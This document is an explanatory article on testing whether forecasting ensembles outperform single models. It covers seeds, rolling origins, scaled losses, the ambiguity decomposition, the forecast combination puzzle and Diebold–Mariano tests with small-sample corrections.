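# How to test whether one forecasting method beats another: ensembles, random seeds and benchmark time series

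## What is compared and where the randomness comes from

Forecast evaluation measures how well methods predict the future values of a quantity, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly sales. Researchers usually do this on benchmark time series by hiding the last part of each series, running the competing methods on the rest, and measuring how far the forecasts are from the hidden values. Many papers report that an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models, has smaller errors than a single model, but the difference can be small. In their paper on *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn that claims of a new best method often rest on small improvements, which may disappear when the choice of tasks changes slightly.

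A statistical test can help distinguish a real advantage from luck, but only once the claim is clear. "This ensemble beats that model" can mean at least four things. It may mean that the ensemble will keep beating the model on one series, such as a particular city's electricity load. It may mean that the ensemble will also win on similar series, so a utility in another city should expect the same result. The claim may be about these particular trained networks, with their current weights. Or it may be about the training procedure, so that anyone who retrains the ensemble from scratch should see it win again.

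Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two imaginary products to distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produces it. One firm sells an instrument for recognising blood cells. It trains one classifier and ships it inside the instrument, so it needs the best classifier. Another firm sells an email program that learns to filter junk mail, so it ships the learning algorithm and needs the best one. A forecasting team that has trained five networks and will use exactly those five needs to evaluate those trained networks, like the blood-cell firm. A paper that recommends training five networks and averaging them makes a claim about the procedure, which is what most papers seem to intend.

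In economics, Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2006, further widened what is compared. They compare "forecasting methods", which include the model, the estimation procedure and the span of past data used for fitting. They do so because a good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a cruder one. If an ensemble beats a rival that had a shorter training history, the result applies to the whole method, and combining forecasts may have contributed little to it.

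### Series, origins and test periods

A series is a sequence of values over time, $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and a data set is a collection of series, such as the daily sales of every product in a shop. The forecast origin is the date from which a method forecasts, and the horizon is how many steps ahead it forecasts. With origin $T$ and horizon $H$, a method uses the values up to $y_T$ to produce the forecasts $\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+H}$. A task is a data set with a fixed horizon, cut-off dates and error measure.

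With ten years of monthly data, an analyst might use months 1 to 84 as the training period, to fit the model's parameters, and months 85 to 96 as the validation period, to choose settings or the weights of an ensemble. Months 97 to 120 are then the test period, and nothing in them should influence any earlier choice, though it is easy to break this rule by accident. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) simulated a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus noise. The best possible forecast for such a series is the "naive" one, which repeats the last observed value, and it had a root mean squared error of 3.46. A model that first decomposed the whole series, including the test period, had an error of 3.12, which should be impossible except by luck. When they redid the decomposition at each forecast origin using only past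 data, the model's error was 5.65.

A single origin at month 96 yields just one forecast for each step ahead, and all of them fall in the same phase of business. Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward and forecasts again. With a 12-month horizon, the analyst can forecast from every month from 96 to 108, which makes 13 origins. At each one the model receives the new data, and the analyst may also refit it on either a growing training window or a fixed-length one that drops the oldest values. The 13 sets of forecasts hold much less information than 13 independent trials would, because their target months overlap heavily. Only the sets from months 96 and 108 have no target month in common.

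### Losses, and why they need scaling

A loss turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The two commonest are

$$\text{squared error} = (y-\hat y)^2, \qquad \text{absolute error} = |y-\hat y|.$$

The choice of error measure can change which method wins. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the distribution of possible outcomes, while for absolute error it is the median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true conditional mean, while another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the outcomes were so skewed that their median was less than half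 their mean.

Training a method on one error measure and scoring it on another can also bias a comparison of an ensemble with a single model. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by absolute error but train the new method on absolute error and its competitors on squared error. They also cite work in which the same methods came out best on many measures when the samples were large, so the mismatch does not always change which method wins.

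Some forecasts are quantiles: a forecast at level $q = 0.9$ is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss, in the form that Shchur and colleagues use, is

$$\text{quantile loss} = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the outcome is above the forecast,}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if it is below.} \end{cases}$$

At $q=0.9$, a forecast 10 units too low has a loss of 18, and one 10 units too high has a loss of 2. At $q=0.5$ the formula reduces to the absolute error.

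None of these losses can simply be averaged across series, because their size depends on the units. An average absolute error of 10 is presumably good on a series with a typical value of 1,000 and very bad on one with a typical value of 1. In a plain average over both, the large series would decide nearly everything, and converting it from dollars to cents could change the winner. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides by the error that a naive forecast made on the training data. With a seasonal version of the naive forecast, which repeats the value from $m$ steps earlier, the formula for one series is

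$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|.$$

Suppose the history is 10, 12, 11, 15, 14 and $m=1$. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 4 and 1, so their mean is $a=2$. If the forecasts for the next two steps are 16 and 16 and the outcomes are 15 and 19, the mean absolute error is 2 and the MASE is $2/2=1$. Since $a$ here measures one-step errors, a MASE above 1 at a long horizon does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better at that horizon.

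Averaging scaled errors can still mislead, as Davydenko and Fildes (2016) illustrate in *Forecast Error Measures* with two series. A method has half the error of the naive forecast on one series and twice its error on the other. The gain and the loss are equal in proportion, yet the ratios average to $(0.5+2)/2 = 1.25$, as if the naive forecast were better. Their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5\times 2}=1$, which correctly indicates a tie. MASE averaged over series is an arithmetic mean of such ratios, so it has the same bias. It can also become very large if one series has a nearly flat history, because $a$ is then close to zero. As a compromise, Shchur and colleagues use MASE within each task, then take the geometric mean across tasks of each model's error relative to a baseline.

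### Kinds of ensemble

The models in an ensemble are its members. A seed is the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data batches. A seed ensemble trains the same model several times with different seeds and averages the forecasts. A mixed ensemble combines models of different types, such as a neural network and a set of decision trees. A weighted ensemble gives some members more weight than others, often based on their validation errors. Stacking learns how to combine the members by fitting another model to their forecasts on data left out of their training. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) is a recent example of stacking, and it also covers a plain mean and the selection of a single model.

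Averaging tends to help because errors that the members do not share partly cancel. Whether the ensemble wins depends on what it is compared with. It can beat its average member, meaning its error is lower than the mean of its members' errors, and still lose to its best member. It may also lose to a tuned single model, meaning one whose settings were chosen by a search on validation data with a stated budget.

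### The table of results

A full comparison produces a table of errors $L_{m,d,o,s}$, with one error for each combination of method $m$, data set $d$, origin $o$ and seed $s$. Here is a small example with invented MASE values.

| Method | Seed | Data set A, origin 1 | Data set A, origin 2 | Data set B, origin 1 | Data set B, origin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
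| Single model | 2 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Ensemble | 1 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble | 2 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Over the whole table, the ensemble has a lower loss than the single model, 0.85 against 0.87. Someone who ran only seed 1 on data set A from origin 1 would have seen the single model win, with 0.90 against 0.91. For a seed ensemble of five members, "seed 2" means five new seeds, because each repetition must cover the whole ensemble. The loss differential is the ensemble's loss minus the single model's loss on the same target, so a negative value favours the ensemble.

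The numbers in this table depend on chance in three ways, and each corresponds to a different population, meaning the set of cases to which a test's result can generalize.

Time is the most familiar source of randomness. The other method might have done better in a different test period. Repeating the comparison over many forecast origins supports a conclusion about other periods of the same series, provided the series keeps behaving much as it has. Refitting the methods at every origin changes the training data along with the test data, and these are two of the sources of variation that Dietterich lists for classifiers.

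Results on many data sets support a conclusion about other, similar data sets, but which ones count as similar is unclear because benchmarks are not random samples. Shchur and colleagues assembled their benchmark from public collections, so the population is something like the data sets that people publish. They also mostly avoid using one data set at several forecast horizons, arguing that this creates correlated tasks and adds little insight.

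The remaining source of randomness is the training run. Retraining with new seeds on the same data and test period supports a conclusion about the training procedure on that data. Results can vary widely between runs. A paper on FiLM, a neural network for long horizons, reported a mean squared error of 0.727 for exchange rates up to 720 days ahead, against 0.817 for the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code in five trials, each an average over five seeds, and got values from 1.100 to 1.491, all worse than naive. They attributed the published result to chance. But their trials have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the published figure is almost four standard deviations below their mean. A difference in the set-up seems at least as likely an explanation as a lucky seed.

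The largest source of randomness probably depends on the model. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, found that the random split into training and test data affected results more than the randomness of training did, and that training randomness was larger for neural networks than for tree-based methods. Random splits differ from forecast origins, so the ordering may not carry over to forecasting. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of settings all affected results markedly. They recommend varying many sources together, which brought an imperfect estimate closer to the ideal one with a fifty-first of the computation the ideal one requires.

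The unit of analysis is what the analyst counts as one independent observation: an origin, a series, a data set or a training run. Ten data sets with 13 origins and five seeds each yield 650 errors per method. For a claim about new data sets, there are still only ten observations, and treating the 650 errors as independent would be pseudo-replication.

### Testing vocabulary, with an example

Suppose the claim is about new data sets, and a researcher has averaged each method's MASE over forecast origins on eight data sets (the figures are again invented).

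| Data set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.080 |
| Ensemble | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.68 | 1.055 |
| Difference | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.025 |

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test tries to refute, here that the mean difference over the whole population of data sets is zero. A $t$-test divides the observed mean difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the eight differences over the square root of eight:

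$$t = \frac{-0.025}{0.0256/\sqrt{8}} = -2.76.$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.028, below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.046 to −0.004. Intervals built this way contain the true mean difference in 95% of repeated studies. This interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the advantage could be too small to matter in practice.

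All of this depends on pairing, which means comparing both methods on the same data sets. If the researcher had treated the two rows as separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.177 instead of 0.009, because data sets differ far more in difficulty than the methods differ in skill. The p-value would have been 0.89, and the interval would have been −0.41 to 0.36. Raste and colleagues therefore advise using the same training and test subsets for every algorithm. Seeds do not pair up this way, because seed 1 of one network design generally has nothing to do with seed 1 of another.

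A test's size is the rate at which it rejects a true null hypothesis. At a threshold of 0.05 the size should be 5%, but it can be far higher when the test's assumptions fail. Dietterich found this problem in a popular $t$-test on repeated random splits of one data set and concluded that nobody should use it. In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) construct a test for forecasts over time that keeps the correct size despite the noise from fitting the models.

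A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the true mean difference were −0.025 and the differences varied as they do in the table, eight data sets would give a power of about 66%. About a third of such studies would miss the ensemble's advantage, which could lead to the wrong conclusion that the two methods are equally good. Sixteen data sets would raise the power to about 95%. Extra seeds on the same eight data sets would help only by averaging out training noise, because they would not reduce the variation in the ensemble's true advantage across data sets.

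## Theory: why an average of forecasts beats its average member

Under squared error, an average of several forecasts always does at least as well as its members on average. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and needs no assumptions about the data or the models. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) set it out for ensembles of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and researchers now call it the ambiguity decomposition.

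Let $f_1,\dots,f_K$ be the members' forecasts of an outcome $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each member's error has two parts:

$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term $2(f_i-\bar f)(\bar f-y)$ averages to zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K(f_i-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

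The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts around the ensemble mean. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance the ambiguity.

Suppose the outcome is 10 and the forecasts are 8, 11 and 13, with an average of 10.67. The forecasts' squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, with a mean of 4.67. Their squared distances from the average forecast are 7.11, 0.11 and 5.44, with a mean of 4.22. The average forecast's squared error is $0.67^2\approx0.44$, which equals $4.67-4.22$ up to rounding.

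In this example the ensemble also beats its best member, whose squared error is 1, but the algebra does not guarantee that. If the outcome had been 13, the spread would still have been 4.22, but the average member's squared error would have been 9.67 and the ensemble's 5.44. Two of the three members, with squared errors of 4 and 0, would have beaten the ensemble.

The spread does not depend on the outcome, so a forecaster can calculate it in advance. If the members all make the same mistake, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error. More disagreement helps only if the members do not get worse. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase disagreement by training five networks on 200 examples and holding out a different part of the data from each. Holding out 40 examples per network gave about the same ensemble error as holding out none. In other set-ups, holding out data sometimes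 helped and sometimes hurt.

The decomposition also covers weighted averages if the weights are positive, sum to one, and also apply to the members' errors and the spread. It does not cover medians. With forecasts of 0, 0 and 3 and an outcome of 3, the median has a squared error of 9, while the members' squared errors average 6. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, although it requires squared error and an arithmetic mean.

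### Other losses

For other losses the argument relies on convexity. A loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the individual forecasts' losses. Squared error, absolute error and quantile loss are all convex, so under any of them the ensemble cannot do worse than its average member. In the example with an outcome of 10, the members' absolute errors are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2, and the ensemble's absolute error is 0.67.

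Under absolute error, an ensemble can tie with its average member even when the members disagree. If the outcome had been 15, all three forecasts would have been too low, by 7, 4 and 2, and the ensemble's error would have equaled the mean of those errors, 4.33. Averaging helps under absolute error only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome.

The guarantee still holds when errors are divided by a series' scale, as in MASE, and when they are then averaged arithmetically over series. It can fail under the geometric mean that Shchur and colleagues use across tasks. Suppose two members have relative errors of 1 and 4 on one task and 4 and 1 on another, with both forecasts on the same side of the outcome in each task. The ensemble's error is 2.5 on both tasks, so its geometric mean is also 2.5, which is worse than the geometric mean of 2 that each member gets.

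Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that an ensemble's expected loss never rises as members are added if, and only if, the loss is convex. They assume that the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about which are better, and seed ensembles satisfy this. For a fixed set of different models, the result holds for the average loss over all subsets of each size. In the example with an outcome of 10, single forecasts have a mean squared error of 4.67, pairs 1.50, and all three together 0.44. But the pair 8 and 11 has a squared error of 0.25, so adding 13 to it raises the error.

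When the loss is not convex, good ensembles tend to improve as they grow and bad ones tend to deteriorate. Mattei and Garreau illustrate this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign lesions. As they added members, the share of correct diagnoses showed no clear trend, while the cross-entropy, a convex loss on the predicted probabilities, kept falling. The same problem should arise when forecasts are scored only on whether they got the direction of change right.

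### Comparisons that an ensemble can lose

This arithmetic makes it nearly useless to test the popular null hypothesis that an ensemble is only as accurate as its average member. Under squared error, the ensemble's loss is lower than its average member's by exactly the spread on every target, so we know without a test that the hypothesis is false whenever the members disagree. Given enough targets, a test will reject it, but that shows little more than that the members' forecasts differ. The size of the gap can still be worth reporting.

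Comparing a seed ensemble with one run of the same network has almost the same defect. A fresh run has the same expected error as the average member, so the ensemble is ahead in expectation before the experiment starts, although the single run can still win by luck. To learn more, a researcher needs an opponent that could really be better:

- The best member. This is a harsh standard, because nobody knows which member it is until after the test, and the lowest of several noisy test errors is partly luck.
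- The member with the lowest validation error. Someone who did not want to run an ensemble could actually use this one.
- A tuned single model, with its search budget stated. The ensemble's members may all have mediocre settings, in which case averaging might only make up for poor tuning.
- A single model given the same compute. Ten networks cost about ten times as much to train and run as one, and the same resources could pay for a larger network or longer training.

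A single model does not always beat an ensemble that uses the same compute. Wood and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which diverse ensembles matched large single models with less computation. But Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, notes that if one forecast is already the best possible, combining it with an inferior one cannot improve it.

### How correlation limits the gain

How much an ensemble gains depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose that every member is unbiased with error variance $s^2$, and that any two members' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error then contains $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$ each:

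$$\frac{Ks^2+K(K-1)rs^2}{K^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

The table gives the ensemble's expected squared error as a fraction of one member's.

| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0.9$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.901 |
| $r=0.5$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.505 |

Each member's error is in effect the sum of a part that all members share, with variance $rs^2$, and a part specific to that member, with variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging $K$ members divides the variance of the specific part by $K$ but does not change the shared part, so the gains level off as $K$ grows. Ten members achieve nine-tenths of the gain that an infinite number would. At $r=0.9$, ten members reduce squared error by 9% and root mean squared error by less than 5%.

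A tuned single model would therefore match this ensemble if its squared error were 9% below the average member's. At $r=0.5$ its squared error would need to be 45% lower, which seems much harder. The correlation between a real ensemble's members and the improvement from tuning the single model both have to be measured, because no proof can establish them.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, estimated the correlations between economists' forecast errors, using real GDP forecasts from pairs of economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with at least 40 periods in common. Every forecaster misses the same unpredictable shocks, so the study tried to remove these by comparing each forecast with an estimate of the predictable part of GDP. The remaining correlations ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 1, and most were high. These figures may be too high, because mistakes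 in the estimate of the predictable part would affect all forecasters alike. But the formula above applies to the full forecast errors, including the shocks, and those were even more correlated. The errors of networks that share an architecture and training data, and differ only in their seeds, could well be as correlated as those of these economists.

Members can also differ in the information they have. Wallis considers $N$ forecasters who share one public signal and each have a private one. If every signal has an error variance of 1, a single forecaster who combines the two signals has an expected squared error of 0.5. For the average of ten such forecasts it is 0.275, as the formula gives for $r=0.5$, and for one forecaster with all eleven signals it would be 0.09. The average does worse because it gives too much weight to the public signal, which is in all ten forecasts. So an ensemble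 of models that each use only some of the inputs can have a much larger error than one model that uses them all.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights seem wasteful when some members are better than others. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the weight on the first forecast that minimises the error variance is

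$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}}.$$

Krogh and Vedelsby point out that in a larger ensemble, one member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that it should get no weight. Yet in practice, equal weights often beat estimated optimal weights. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

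Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that equal weights often beat estimated optimal weights because of errors in estimating the weights. Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.1 and an error covariance of 0.8. The optimal weight on the first forecast is 0.6, which gives an error variance of 0.920, against 0.925 for equal weights. An analyst who does not know this weight has to estimate it from $T$ past errors. According to Elliott and Liao, estimating the weights for $m$ forecasts adds about $(m-1)/T$ of the optimal error variance, even in favourable conditions. With two forecasts and 30 past errors, the addition is $0.920/30=0.031$, six times the 0.005 that the optimal weight could gain. The analyst would need more than 184 past errors, or over 15 years of monthly data, for the estimated weight to beat equal weights.

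Smith and Wallis also support the popular compromise of ignoring the covariances when estimating the weights. Each forecast then gets a weight inversely proportional to its own mean squared error, which is 0.52 for the better forecast in the example. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, compared these options on simulated series, with 30 observations to estimate the weights and a million repetitions. When the two forecasts were similar in quality, estimated optimal weights generally gave an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights, while the compromise raised it by about 1% at most. When one forecast was much better, both kinds of estimated weights gave a lower error variance than equal weights, by up to about 15%. Equal weights can therefore be a poor choice for an ensemble of very unequal members.

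The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains from optimal weights are small. Elliott and Liao tested this by generating random correlation matrices for groups of equally accurate forecasters, excluding negative correlations and negative optimal weights. In the vast majority of cases, equal weights increased the error by less than 5% relative to optimal weights. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, estimating the weights adds about 6% to the error, which outweighs the possible gain in nearly all cases. When the gains were as large as these restrictions allow, the optimal strategy was to drop some forecasts and average the rest. The assumption of equal accuracy excludes the cases in which weights should help most. *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out that the analysis also assumes unbiased forecasts.

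Estimation error may not be the only cause. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also lists sudden changes in the process that generates the data, which can make old weights obsolete, and forecasts that are all so weak that the optimal weights are nearly equal. *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes addressing the problem with a neural network that learns to estimate the weights from simulated series, where the true weights are known. Stacking also estimates its combination from data, so it is subject to estimation error too, though a stacker that learns from many series at once has far more observations.

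Weak tests may also contribute to the puzzle. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated a case where the optimal weight was 0.25 and tested equal weights against estimated optimal ones. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the difference less than half the time. They trace the low power to the usual practice of fitting the members first and the weights afterwards. In their analysis, fitting the members and weights together, where feasible, avoids the puzzle. Their theory relies on large-sample approximations, so the advantage is less certain for short series.

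### Combining forecasts inside one network

Lu, Meng and Chen (2025), in *ReNF*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also train forecasts and their combination together, but inside a single neural network. Their starting point is a "variance reduction hypothesis", according to which a neural forecaster should generate several forecasts and combine them. For $c$ forecasts over $L$ steps, they bound the expected total absolute error of the average by

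$$L\left(\sigma+b+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt c}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the noise in the data, $b$ bounds the model's bias, and $\lambda^2$ bounds the forecasts' mean square. Four forecasts would halve the last term. However, the proof assumes that the forecasts are independent. If their errors have correlation $r$, the standard deviation of the average levels off at $s\sqrt r$ instead of falling to zero. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic here and present the bound as a motivating heuristic.

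The network is a chain of blocks. With a horizon of 720 steps and four blocks, the first block forecasts steps 1 to 180 from the history. The second uses the history and that forecast to predict steps 1 to 360, redoing the first 180. The last block predicts all 720 steps, and its output is the final forecast. During training, each block has its own loss, and the network learns how much weight to give the history and the previous forecast.

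On seven of eight data sets, ReNF had a lower mean squared error than all nine recent models it was compared with, by about 2–5% against the closest rival. On the eighth, which records road traffic, TimeBridge had the lower error, 0.357 against ReNF's 0.365, but needed about 20 times as much computation. These runs used one fixed seed, so they don't show how much of a 2% lead would remain after retraining with other seeds. Lu and colleagues also smoothed the network's weights during training, which may account for part of the lead.

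There is better evidence that the intermediate forecasts help. At 720 steps, going from one block to six reduced the error from 0.426 to 0.402 on the traffic data, but only from 0.311 to 0.307 on the weather data. Adding depth without intermediate forecasts brought no such improvement.

Lu and colleagues then tested the hypothesis with an "oracle" that uses the true outcomes to pick the closest of the network's forecasts at each time step. On electricity data this reduced the error from 0.145 to 0.100, and the oracle's error kept falling as they added forecasts. They take this as support for the hypothesis, but the support is weak because an extra candidate can never make the best available choice worse. Combining forecasts can also do better than the oracle. With forecasts of 8, 11 and 13 and an outcome of 10, the oracle would pick 11 and have a squared error of 1, while the plain average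 has a squared error of 0.44.

ReNF combines forecasts, but it is one network trained once from one seed. It is best treated as a single model in a test, because it takes a single model's compute to train and run. If it beats a seed ensemble of another network, the result is evidence against that ensemble but not against combining forecasts.

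## Testing two forecasters over time on one series

On a single series, such as one city's electricity load, the only way to repeat a comparison is to move the forecast origin and forecast again. The standard test for the resulting sequence of paired losses is the Diebold–Mariano test (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) introduces it with two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from bond prices. Suppose the mean squared error is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bond-price forecast. The survey's lead may be luck, because one forecast would come out ahead even if the two were equally accurate in the long run.

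### The test step by step

For each of $n$ forecasts, the analyst computes the loss differential $d_t$, again the ensemble's loss minus the single model's, and then averages these differentials to get $\bar d$. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of $d_t$ is zero. The test uses only the loss differentials, so the forecasts can come from a neural network, a survey or a market price. It works with squared error, absolute error and many other losses.

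The standard error of $\bar d$ is difficult to estimate. If the differentials were independent, it would be their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, as in an ordinary $t$-test. But forecasts more than one step ahead overlap. The error of a forecast made on Monday for Wednesday includes the surprises of Tuesday and Wednesday, and the error of one made on Tuesday for Thursday includes those of Wednesday and Thursday, so both include Wednesday's surprise. In general, two $h$-step forecasts share a surprise if their origins are fewer than $h$ steps apart, so the errors of even the best possible forecasts are correlated up to lag $h-1$. The errors of imperfect forecasts can stay correlated at longer lags.

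The autocovariance at lag $j$ measures how differentials $j$ steps apart vary together:

$$\hat\gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

At lag 0 this is the ordinary variance. Diebold and Mariano add the autocovariances up to lag $h-1$ to get the long-run variance, and divide $\bar d$ by the resulting standard error:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}.$$

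If the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, $DM$ is approximately standard normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

This holds if the differentials have a constant mean, autocovariances that depend only on the lag, and a variance that is finite and above zero. Diebold concedes that this assumption is never exactly true, but considers it a good approximation in many cases and says analysts can check it by plotting the differentials and looking for trends or breaks. Some ensembles come close to violating the requirement that the variance be above zero.

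In small samples the test tends to reject too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by a factor below one:

$$DM^*=DM\times\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}.$$

The corrected test also uses a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal. For one-step forecasts, it is the same as an ordinary paired $t$-test.

### An example with twelve forecasts

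Suppose an ensemble and a single model each make twelve two-step forecasts, with these loss differentials (invented, in squared units of the series):

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_t$ | −4 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −5 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $d_t-\bar d$ | −2 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

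The mean differential is −2, which favours the ensemble. The squared deviations sum to 72, so $\hat\gamma_0=72/12=6$. The products of neighbouring deviations sum to 36, so $\hat\gamma_1=36/12=3$. For two-step forecasts, the long-run variance is therefore $6+2\times3=12$, twice the ordinary variance. This makes the mean of these twelve differentials about as precise as the mean of six independent ones.

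| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary $t$-test, ignoring autocorrelation | −2.71 | 0.020 |
| Diebold–Mariano, normal distribution | −2.00 | 0.046 |
| Diebold–Mariano with the small-sample correction | −1.75 | 0.11 |

The evidence for the ensemble looks weak after both adjustments, although it looks fairly strong if the analyst ignores the overlap. The corrected 95% confidence interval for the mean differential runs from −4.5 to 0.5.

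If the same numbers came from four-step forecasts, the formula would include two more autocovariances, $\hat\gamma_2=-2.25$ and $\hat\gamma_3=-4.75$, and the estimated long-run variance would be $6+2(3-2.25-4.75)=-2$. A true variance cannot be negative, and the statistic cannot be computed because it requires the square root of this estimate.

### How often the test fails in small samples

Diebold and Mariano knew that the variance estimate could be negative but expected this to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that it is common with few forecasts and long horizons. They simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasters 10,000 times for each combination of sample size and horizon. With six-step forecasts and no autocorrelation in the errors, the estimate was negative in 42% of samples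 of 8 forecasts, 22% of samples of 16, 9% of samples of 32 and 2% of samples of 64. Negative estimates were somewhat less frequent when the errors were autocorrelated.

They then imitated a published study of euro-area inflation. About 15% of the variance estimates were negative with 25 forecasts eight quarters ahead, and about a third were negative with 21 forecasts twelve quarters ahead. The same problem arises when a benchmark scores a long horizon from about 20 origins.

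An analyst who gets a negative estimate has to do something about it. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating it as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and always rejects the null hypothesis. The cautious choice is never to reject in such cases. A third option is the Bartlett estimator, which gives distant lags less weight and cannot be negative. Coroneo and Iacone proposed another estimator that cannot be negative. It measures the strength of the slowest cycles in the differentials:

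$$\hat\omega^2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac1n\left|\sum_{t=1}^n d_t\,e^{-2\pi i jt/n}\right|^2,$$

where $m$ is the cube root of $n$, rounded down. The statistic then follows a $t$ distribution with only $2m$ degrees of freedom, which makes it harder to reject. For the twelve differentials above, $m=2$ and the long-run variance is 17.2. The statistic is −1.67 and the p-value 0.17, whatever the horizon.

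The table gives results from Harvey and colleagues for 16 six-step forecasts. The tests use the 10% level, so each should falsely reject close to 10% of the time. The last column gives each test's power when one forecaster's mean squared error is seven times the other's and the errors have no autocorrelation, after adjusting the test so that its false rejection rate is 10%.

| Approach | False rejections, no autocorrelation | False rejections, strong autocorrelation | Power |
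|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if the variance is negative | 34% | 28% | – |
| Do not reject if it is negative | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Bartlett estimator throughout | 23% | 31% | 68% |
| Coroneo and Iacone | 9% | 12% | 63% |

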